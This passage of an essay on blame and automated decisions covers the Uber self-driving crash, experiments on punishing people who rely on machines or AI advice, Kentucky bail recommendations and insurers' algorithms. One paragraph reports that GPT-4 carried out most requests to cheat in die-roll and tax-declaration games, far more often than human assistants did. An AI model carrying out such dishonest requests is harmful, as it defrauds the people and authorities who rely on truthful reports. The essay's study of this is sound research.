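The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law prohibits using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so this ranking is not a verdict. Its chairman, quoted by Insurance Journal (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain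 of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. One of them argued that a crash was only a matter of time with a single employee in the car, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

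### Telling a crumple zone from negligence

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes people who are blamed for a failure they had limited control over. The operators at Three Mile Island fit the term because they had misleading information, though they were paying attention and trying to solve the problem. Vasquez was the only person convicted over Herzberg's death, but she fits the term less well because she had a clear view of the road, working brakes and enough time to use them.

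To tell the two situations apart, we can imagine a competent and conscientious person in the operator's place, with the same information, equipment and time. If the harm would probably have happened anyway, most of the blame belongs elsewhere. This was probably the case at Three Mile Island, where anyone reading those instruments might have thought there was too much water, but probably not in Tempe. The Air France pilots are harder to judge. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover from the stall, a basic manoeuvre, but they had to do it amid dozens of alarms and a stall warning that started when they did the right thing.

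This test considers one operator on one night, whereas Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. The NTSB reviewed research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and notice its failures less often the more reliable it is. If an operator had a 1 in 1,000 chance of not watching the road for a dangerously long time during a shift, 100 shifts a day would lead to about one such lapse every ten days. A manager could be nearly certain that some operators would eventually stop paying attention, even though each could have paid attention on any given night.

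Uber was therefore responsible for relying on a single person's unbroken attention, and Vasquez was responsible for her own inattention. If she was watching the programme, as the authorities said, the fact that attention drifts doesn't fully excuse her, because she chose to play it. Her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's, and a negligent operator can still serve as a crumple zone if everyone stops asking questions once she has been found guilty. That did not entirely happen in this case, since Uber had to stop testing in Arizona and later restored the second operator, but only Vasquez was criminally convicted.

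The caseworker at the benefits agency is closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, because a conscientious colleague would probably have signed too. Unlike the operators, he could have got better information by asking for payslips.

### Punishing people who relied on a machine

Experimenters can test whether an operator would get less blame if a person took the machine's place, which nobody can do with a real accident. These experiments usually put small sums of money at stake instead of lives.

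In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. That participant earned a bonus if one answer, picked at random from the ten, was correct. The delegate was a fellow participant for 76 of the 149 and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so that nobody had reason to think it more or less accurate.

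That participant could raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros. Participants made this choice for every possible case before learning what had happened. The table shows the average adjustments, all of which were positive.

| | Used own answers | Used delegate's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, human delegate available | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Failure, machine delegate available | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |
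| Success, human delegate available | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Success, machine delegate available | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |

People whose machine failed did 4.43 units better than people who failed by themselves, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). People whose human delegate failed did not differ significantly from those who failed by themselves. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

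The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Even people who failed received a reward on average, so the finding is that a machine's failure reduced the delegator's reward by less. Feier and colleagues also report no direct test of whether the 4.43 for machines is larger than the 0.97 for humans. The gap is about 3.5 units, or 35 cents. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a standard error of about 2.7 units, so the gap could easily have arisen by chance. Delegating to a machine also earned an extra 3.22 units after a success, nearly as much as after a failure. That extra reward was not significant, but participants may have liked delegation to a machine slightly more, whatever the result.

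There was little sign that people used the machine to escape punishment. In the machine group, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the human group, and this difference could also be due to chance. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a larger experiment on advice, with hypotheses and sample size registered in advance. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a carbon-offsetting charity got 40. Some first read advice, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4, to choose the selfish option or the prosocial one. Then 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, each received 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker. Each point spent cost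 the decision-maker three. Since 100 points were worth £4, punishment cost both of them money.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, a penalty of about 65 pence. They spent 4.34 points (about 52 pence) if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and 6.12 points (about 73 pence) if he had ignored prosocial advice. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth.

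Whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no detectable difference to how many points evaluators spent. After selfish advice, they spent 4.35 points when the adviser was a person and 4.33 when it was an AI. After prosocial advice, they spent 6.21 and 6.03, respectively. With so many evaluators, this is fairly good evidence that any true difference was small. For selfish advice, the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about a third of a point out of 20.

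The evaluators did not read the advice and knew only whether it was selfish or prosocial. The experiment therefore does not show whether a long, persuasive argument from an AI would excuse someone more or less than a short one from a person. Unlike a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis, the decision-makers were also not mistaken about the facts. They knew that following selfish advice meant keeping money from a charity.

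### Dividing responsibility between human and AI

Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, meaning that evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to people who had followed an AI. The difference is only two points, and the researchers had not predicted it, so it needs replication.

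In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a similar but larger effect in four studies with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was a person, and the other was an AI system in half of the stories and a human colleague in the rest. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants did not learn which member had made it. They used sliders to divide responsibility between the two.

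In every study, participants held the human more responsible alongside an AI than alongside another person. The difference ranged from 7 points out of 100 to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two slightly different averages for one group). It was largest in a story about an employee whose team had falsified clients' financial information, but it was still 11 points when the mistake was only a filing error that made colleagues work overtime.

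Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act than a human employee. In one study, participants' ratings of the team members' autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after dividing up the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that fitted the answer they had just given. The researchers did not preregister the studies. Four consistent results make it unlikely that the effect is a fluke, but all four came from similar stories about the same kind of workplace.

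The sliders make the results harder to interpret. A participant who wants to give the AI less responsibility has to give the human more, even if he blames her no more than he would have if she had worked with a human colleague. According to Nyilasy and colleagues, participants had no reason to blame either member, so the rational answer was an even split. That seems right for two employees but not for an employee and a machine, because someone who believes that an AI system can't be morally responsible for anything should assign all the responsibility to the human. On that view, participants gave the human too little responsibility, since her averages beside an AI were only between 48 and 66. The answers also varied more than they did for two humans, which suggests that people disagreed about whether a machine can share responsibility.

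### Why the results differ

| | Feier and colleagues | Leib and colleagues | Nyilasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine did | The whole task | Gave advice | Worked in a team with the human |
| Who caused the bad result | Known | Known | Unknown |
| What participants did | Changed one person's pay | Paid to reduce one person's pay | Divided responsibility on a slider |
| Effect of a machine in place of a person | Perhaps more lenient | None on punishment | Human held more responsible |

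Participants in the loan stories had to divide responsibility, whereas the two studies of punishment measured only how participants treated one person. Many people seem to doubt that a machine can take half the responsibility, as a colleague plausibly can. This may be why Leib and colleagues found a small difference on their responsibility slider but none in the money the same evaluators spent on punishment. Another possibility is that evaluators thought a person who followed an AI was slightly more responsible, but not by enough to spend more on punishing them.

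Blame probably also depends on what people know about the cause of the error. In the puzzle experiment, participants judged a case in which the machine had definitely given the wrong answer and the delegator could do nothing about it after delegating. In the loan stories, the human might have made the mistake herself or failed to catch the AI's, so participants could rely on their own assumptions about who is normally in charge.

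This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study varied the machine's role, the measure and the cause one at a time. The leniency towards people who delegate to machines may also be due to chance, which would leave less to explain. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people who monitored an AI were blamed less than people who worked without one, the opposite of what we would expect from the loan stories.

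The experiment on advice is the closest match to the caseworker at the benefits agency, because he received a recommendation and then decided. It suggests that the public would judge him somewhat more leniently because the tool had recommended suspension, and about as leniently if a fraud consultant had recommended it instead. If nobody could tell whether the mistake came from the tool's data or from his reading of the file, his position would be more like that of the loan officer working alongside an AI.

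### Doctors who follow or reject the AI

In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer studied how a jury might judge doctors who receive advice from AI. They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

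Radiologists face a further difficulty because software may record warnings they dismissed. In an experiment Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The effect was weaker when participants learned how often the AI's warnings were false.

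This information matters because jurors in a lawsuit see only one case. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five show a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag after looking carefully will usually be right, and her patients will avoid needless tests. But a patient who sues will be one of the five, and to jurors who don't know about the other 95, the radiologist will seem to have ignored a clear warning.

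Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that doctors who use AI carry an almost superhuman burden, because people expect them to follow it whenever it is right and overrule it whenever it is wrong, although they often can't tell which it is at the time. Doctors may treat a disease the patient doesn't have if they rely on the AI too much, or miss a disease if they rely on it too little. People may blame them for either mistake, while the hospital that bought the system and the company that built it attract less attention. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to help doctors learn when to rely on AI, instead of leaving each doctor to work it out alone.

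Their argument is strongest when the doctor has no information about the AI's errors in similar cases and nothing on the scan plainly contradicts its recommendation. The mock-juror experiments are also a limited guide to real trials, because participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Still, the experiments show what a doctor might reasonably fear, and that fear could affect her decisions even if real juries are more careful.

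### Whether users feel less responsible

There is little evidence that people feel less responsible for a decision when a machine has helped them than when another person has. Leib and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people who received advice felt they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same extent whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp in which participants divided money between themselves and someone else, sharing the decision with either a person or a machine. Participants' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two groups. They made slightly fewer selfish choices when they shared the decision with a machine, but that difference could have been due to chance.

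Nyilasy and colleagues even found an increase. In three of their studies, some or all of the participants imagined that they belonged to the team that had made the mistake. They blamed themselves more alongside an AI than alongside a colleague, by 47.8 points out of 100 to 40.8 in one study, 58.9 to 48.5 in another, and 55.6 to 45.3 in the last. This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and an AI would be a convenient target that can't object. But these participants had to answer with a slider, and imagining that one has wronged a loan applicant is much easier than admitting it to an employer.

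The last of these studies allows a comparison with outside observers. Participants who read about an employee called Jo gave her 64.1 points when she worked with an AI, while those who imagined themselves in her position gave themselves 55.6. When the colleague was human, the figures were 55.1 for Jo and 45.3 for oneself. Participants' scores for themselves were lower than the scores for Jo by 8.5 points with an AI and 9.8 with a human, and the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant. People seem to judge themselves more leniently than others would, to about the same degree whether they work with an AI or a person.

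People can also accept too much responsibility. Elish warns that operators and consumers who believe an accident was their fault may never use their legal rights against the company that made the machine.

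## Using advice as protection from blame

In Leib and colleagues' experiment, evaluators punished selfish people less if those people had received selfish advice. A decision-maker who expects such leniency has a reason to follow advice even when he thinks it is bad. The caseworker at the benefits agency may doubt the score of 83, but if he signs and the claimant turns out to be honest, he can point to the recommendation. If he refuses and it turns out she committed fraud, the refusal will look like his mistake alone.

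### Blame avoidance and deference

Political scientists call this motive blame avoidance. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. One strategy he lists is passing the buck, or getting someone else to make the awkward decision.

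Hood, in *The Blame Game*, finds blame avoidance at every level of government and public organisations. A review published by the LSE lists the book's three kinds of strategy. Presentational strategies change how events are described, agency strategies change who is formally responsible, and policy or operational strategies change how people do the work. A benefits agency could use a fraud score for all three. Its press office can quote the score to reporters, the agency can make scoring a supplier's job, and managers can tell caseworkers to follow the score so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement.

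Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. A director who decides to close an office and then pays a consultant to recommend closing it is anticipating blame. If she mentions an old report only after the closure has gone wrong, she is reacting to blame.

A person who defers to an adviser believes the advice, while a person who wants protection from blame only has to be able to cite it. Both do what the adviser recommends, so their behavior can look the same. If nobody would ever find out what the fraud tool had recommended, a caseworker who trusted it would still follow it, but one who wanted protection would have no reason to. If caseworkers learned privately that the tool's score was no better than a coin toss, while the public still trusted it, those who had deferred to the score would stop following it, but those who feared blame would carry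 on.

Most people are probably a mixture of the two, and a caseworker who is safer following the score has a motive to believe in it. We should also be careful not to overstate blame avoidance. According to the LSE review, Hood avoids doing so because politicians and senior managers also try to claim credit.

### The Kentucky bail law

The best evidence that protection from blame changes real decisions comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may let the defendant go home until trial or require money first. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes Keith White, a Kentucky man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set his bail at $7,500 in 2018. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

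Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened when Kentucky began recommending to judges how to act on risk predictions. Predictions and recommendations usually arrive together, which makes it hard to know which of them changed a decision, but Kentucky's judges already had the predictions when the recommendations were introduced.

A court officer calculated each defendant's score from a list of yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no verified means of support added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge and could tell them the risk level but not the score. The judge decided within a few minutes.

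On 8 June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". The scoring method did not change between March 2011 and June 2013, the period Albright studied, so a judge who cared only about the predictions had no new reason to change her decisions.

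### How a recommendation can change the decision

Albright explains that the public can see only one of a judge's two possible mistakes. If a judge releases a man without bail and he commits a crime, newspapers may report the mistake. But if the judge jails a man who would have behaved perfectly, nobody can prove that jailing him was a mistake.

Let p be the probability that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released. Let B be the blame the judge expects if he does, and D the personal cost to her of detaining him. In a simplified version of Albright's model, she detains him when

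p × B > D

Suppose p is 0.2, B is 10 and D is 1.5 (the numbers are invented). The expected blame for releasing him is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so she detains him. Now suppose the legislature recommends release for people like him. If he commits a crime, she can say she followed the recommendation, so B falls to 6. The expected blame is now 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than 1.5, so she releases him, even though she still thinks the probability that he will commit a crime is 0.2.

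She detains defendants whose probability is above D/B. The recommendation raises that threshold from 1.5/10, or 0.15, to 1.5/6, or 0.25. It therefore changes her decision only about defendants whose probability lies between those two figures, whom she now releases instead of detaining.

Albright's full model also allows for defendants who pay bail and go free. D is then the cost of jailing a defendant multiplied by the chance that he can't pay.

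### What happened to bail decisions

The study covers about 131,000 cases. Nine in ten had low or moderate scores, yet before the law judges had decided only about a third of cases without money bail. Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31 per cent.

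The second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line separating moderate from high risk. A defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, scoring moderate instead of high raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points for defendants near the line. Some of this gap existed before the law, because judges were already told which defendants were "moderate" and which were "high", and those just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Albright therefore subtracted the earlier gap.

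| Line between | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference | Did the recommendation also change at this line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points | Yes, after the law |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points | No |

Only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 points avoided money bail, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of roughly 40 per cent.

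But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so part of the increase could come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. The line between low and moderate risk helps to estimate how often judges had already been using the levels. The level changes at that line but the recommendation doesn't, so the gap in judges' decisions across it shows how strongly they responded to the level alone. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, a ratio of 0.8, and Albright infers that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases.

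The correction is therefore a fifth of the effect that the words "moderate" and "high" had at the upper line, which Albright calculates was at most 8.1 points. The recommendation itself then added between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1) and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient decisions of 30 to 40 per cent. These figures come from the April 2025 version of the study. McKay, summarising an earlier draft, gives 50 per cent.

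The range of 30 to 40 per cent allows for one source of confusion but not for the uncertainty in the estimated gaps, especially for the period before the law, which lasted less than three months. A separate check makes the main result more convincing. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from the words "low risk", but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

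### What the Kentucky data leave open

Albright's results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but weaker evidence about why the judges complied. The court records contain bail decisions, but not what each judge feared or what she and the officer discussed. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability.

A judge might have complied because she thought she ought to respect a law passed by elected representatives. She might have inferred that the legislature considered a moderate risk worth taking, and adjusted her own view. Or she might have found it easier to agree than to give a reason over the telephone. Each of these motives would have led to more lenient decisions for the same defendants at the same time. Comparing judges who expected a contested election with judges who expected no opponent could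 help distinguish these motives from fear of blame, which is the only one that should have a clearly larger effect among the first group.

### Judges who cite scores selectively

Interviews can reveal more about motives, though people may not be candid about avoiding blame. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and watched hearings in one of them. Several judges feared that someone they released would hurt somebody. Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in the next day's paper.

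A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall would explain that the score and the statute guided him. He may well have believed the score, but in this account he used it to answer someone who might be angry with him.

In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges would say "despite the risk score" and briefly explain why they were ignoring it. Esthappan concludes that they cited scores when it was to their advantage and ignored them otherwise. Judges risked political damage if someone they released against the score was arrested again, but faced none for being harsher than the score.

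Judges can have good reasons to follow a score only sometimes. A judge called Garcia detained a man with a low score because he faced a battery charge involving a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not include. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also used facts that the algorithm lacked. Another judge, called Brown, relied on the score when he had no time to read the file, which is closer to deference. To identify blame avoidance, we would need to know whether a judge cited the score because it persuaded him or because he expected it to persuade others.

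The score that protects a judge from blame may reflect someone else's discretion. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, mostly in Virginia. Officers there can formally override the tool's recommendation if they write down a reason. Many also described informal ways of changing the answers that go into the score or the recommendation that comes out. One officer discussed whether work a defendant hasn't declared for tax should count as employment. A judge who later cites the score may not know that an officer made such a judgment, for or against the defendant.

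People can also follow advice selectively, in a way that harms particular groups. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

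The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show the same pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier result may also have been less general than it seemed.

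Selective adherence doesn't require fear of blame, since a prejudiced official may sincerely find advice more convincing when it fits his prejudice. But the advice also makes his prejudice easier to defend. An official who suspends a minority claimant can cite the score, and nobody will notice that he ignores equally high scores for other people unless somebody compares his decisions.

### Judges who ignore the tool

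Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing risk tool that the state introduced in 2020. Only two regularly looked at its output, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected a decision. One judge didn't believe the county had such a tool, so they called a supervisor during the interview.

After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk score from what judges saw. If a defendant was at low or high risk, a small box on a form read "Additional Information" to suggest ordering a background report. Otherwise it read "NA". Most judges already had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half did not find them useful. Training had also gone badly, partly because the pandemic began as the tool was coming into use.

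Pruss attributes the judges' indifference to these features of the organisation and the tool, and does not present the study as a test of blame avoidance. But the case suggests that advice can protect a decision-maker only if it makes a recommendation and comes from a source that others recognise. A judge can tell an angry victim that the legislature recommended release, but it would not help the judge to cite a box that makes no recommendation, on a form the victim has never heard of.

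### Vague instructions to a machine

Besides taking a machine's advice, people can protect themselves from blame by giving a machine vague instructions and letting it do something they would be ashamed to do or ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether the type of instruction affects how much people cheat.

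Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned as many US cents as the numbers they reported. An honest person would make about 35 cents on average, and one who always claimed a six would make 60. Some participants reported their own rolls. Others gave a machine one of three kinds of instruction:

- They wrote a rule stating which number to report for each possible roll.
- They chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes and one always reported a six.
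- They set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who or what reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rule | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal the participant set | About 15% |

The first experiment, with 597 participants, required everyone in the last three groups to use the machine. The second, with 801, let participants choose, and about half delegated. The results were very similar.

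Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make it morally easier to cheat. Someone who writes "if I roll a 1, report a 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. This fits the large difference in honesty between people who wrote rules and people who set goals. But it doesn't explain why honesty fell by 20 points even among those who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

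Since the rolls were private, participants had little reason to fear being caught, so a vague instruction mainly protected them from feeling guilty. In an organisation, it could also protect a manager from other people, because an investigator who reads "maximise savings" will find no order to treat anyone unfairly.

These two experiments did not include a human assistant, so they do not show that people cheat more through machines than through other people. Later experiments made that comparison, with participants writing their instructions in ordinary language. In the die game, there was no clear evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked humans to declare (82.9 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent).

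The recipients' responses differed much more than the instructions did. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that human assistants carried out 42 per cent of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, although they could earn a bonus for complying. The language model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax game, the figures were 26 per cent for humans and 61 per cent for GPT-4. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones might refuse more or less often. But the human figures show a safeguard that an organisation may lose when it automates a task, since a clerk can object to an improper request.

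### Health insurers

Lawsuits against American health insurers raise the question of whether companies use algorithms in a similar way. The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or similar place by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. UnitedHealth covers many older people through Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance.

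In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that those doctors considered necessary. They also allege that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. If this is true, an employee who followed the estimate was safe from that discipline, whatever happened to the patient.

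UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what help a patient may need, and said that it bases coverage on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This defence resembles the one SCHUFA made about its credit scores. UnitedHealth says that people made the decisions, which would protect it only if those people were free to disagree with the tool's estimate.

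According to the complaint, more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the tool's overall error rate could be far below 90 per cent. Even so, an insurer that seldom has to defend its denials has little reason to check them.

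In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so a court could consider whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

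Requiring a doctor to sign each denial may not ensure that the doctor weighs the claim. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had first picked out claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of approved tests. Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that the program speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody loses care because the review happens after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and a doctor cannot weigh a claim in about a second.

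### When protection from blame is useful

Protecting people from blame can lead to better decisions if they would otherwise face too much of it. Before the Kentucky law, about a third of the people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors still had to find money for bail. Suppose that the judge in the worked example gives a weight of 10 to a crime by someone she released, because of the headlines, but the harm to the public is only 6. She will jail some people whose detention does more harm than good. A recommendation that reduces her expected blame to 6 corrects this. If the harm to the public were 12, she would already be releasing too many people, and the same recommendation would lead her to release even more.

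Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In Kentucky the legislature did this by setting the line at 14 points. Albright calculates that a line matching judges' existing practice would have been about 4 points, so the legislature was deliberately asking for more leniency. It had the authority to do so, it acted publicly, and voters could hold its members to account. Judges could still refuse to follow the recommendation. Some of the blame for a crime by a released defendant could reasonably move to the legislators who had chosen to accept that risk.

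Legislators may lose less public support than they fear if they accept this blame. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. A governor who defends a bail law after a released defendant commits a crime is in a similar position, though anger about a violent crime may be harder to calm.

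The same protection can encourage harsher decisions when the recommendation is to detain or refuse. Albright quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to let someone go when "you have this thing telling you someone is high risk". A judge who fears press criticism already has a reason to detain, and a high score gives her another. The caseworker at the benefits agency is in a similar position, because the tool recommends only suspensions.

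The director could use this to help claimants by issuing a written instruction to keep paying any flagged claimant whose payslips match her reported earnings. A caseworker who followed it and paid someone with forged payslips could cite the instruction, and the director would have to defend it. Caseworkers would then have less to fear from treating honest claimants fairly, but they would still have to explain themselves if they never looked at the payslips.

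## What advisers and assessors are responsible for

Advisers can defend themselves by saying that somebody else decided. Dennis Thompson discussed this defence in *Ascribing Responsibility to Advisers in Government* (1983). Thompson (2010), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, recalls that Chinese emperors' ministers could reportedly expect to lose their feet or be pickled in brine when a decision went wrong. Advisers to modern governments face milder consequences, but they may still bear considerable responsibility.

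### "I only advised"

Lawyers call the idea behind this defence *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes in between. If someone freely chooses to do harm, that choice may break the causal link to what others did earlier. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not responsible when the customer stabs somebody. According to the student summary of his 1980 article, Thompson accepts that a political adviser can sometimes use this excuse, but not automatically.

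Advisers differ from shopkeepers because they give the decision-maker reasons to act. Applying Thompson's conditions of cause and knowledge to advice shows when the defence fails.

The excuse that an adviser only gave advice is weak when the advice influenced the decision. If a minister has already announced that she will close a hospital and then asks a consultant to endorse the closure, his report changes little, though he may have to answer for lending his name to the decision. If she would have kept the hospital open without his report, he helped to close it. When several advisers all recommend closure, none of them can escape responsibility by saying that the others would have persuaded her anyway, for the same reason that the caseworker at the benefits agency can't point to colleagues who would have signed.

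An adviser also has to answer for foreseeable uses of the advice. A geologist who publishes a paper on an old fault has little idea who will read it. But if she briefs a mayor an hour before his press conference and tells him there is "no evidence of increased danger", she can expect him to tell the public that they are safe, even if she meant only that nobody had looked.

An adviser who knew of a better course and kept quiet has even less of a defence. Suppose a fraud consultant recommends that the benefits agency suspend payments before investigating. He knows from another agency that checking payslips first would catch as much fraud, but he leaves this out because the director seems keen to look tough. She then chooses freely, but only among the options he decided to include in his report.

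A decision-maker's free choice doesn't cancel the adviser's responsibility. If she decides on false or incomplete information, her choice is not informed, so it is doubtful that it breaks the causal link between his advice and the outcome. If she had all the facts and still chose badly, we can blame her fully without excusing him, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* argues that one person can be fully blameworthy, though not necessarily the only one to blame, for what another freely and intentionally does. This happens when the first person intentionally creates the conditions for the action in a way that causes it. A consultant who exaggerated the amount of fraud to get payments suspended would meet this condition. A merely careless consultant would not, but he can still be to blame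 for his carelessness and its foreseeable results.

An adviser who gave sound advice that the decision-maker ignored must still explain what she said and when, but her explanation will probably clear her of blame.

### What an adviser owes

If advisers answer for the foreseeable effects of their advice, they have to make it as accurate as their time and information allow, and say what they did not check. They also have to be specific about how sure they are, because decision-makers have to guess what both "unlikely" and "high risk" mean.

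The duty to warn goes further, because it can require raising a problem nobody asked about. An engineer hired to inspect a bridge's paint should also report any cracks they see. The warning has to reach someone with the authority to act on it, in words that person will understand, so a sentence on page 90 of an annex is hardly enough.

An adviser who learns that a decision-maker is misusing her advice should correct him, and if he persists, she should correct the people he is misleading. She can't monitor every use of a published report, so the duty covers only misuses that she knows about or could easily have expected, and that she has some means of correcting.

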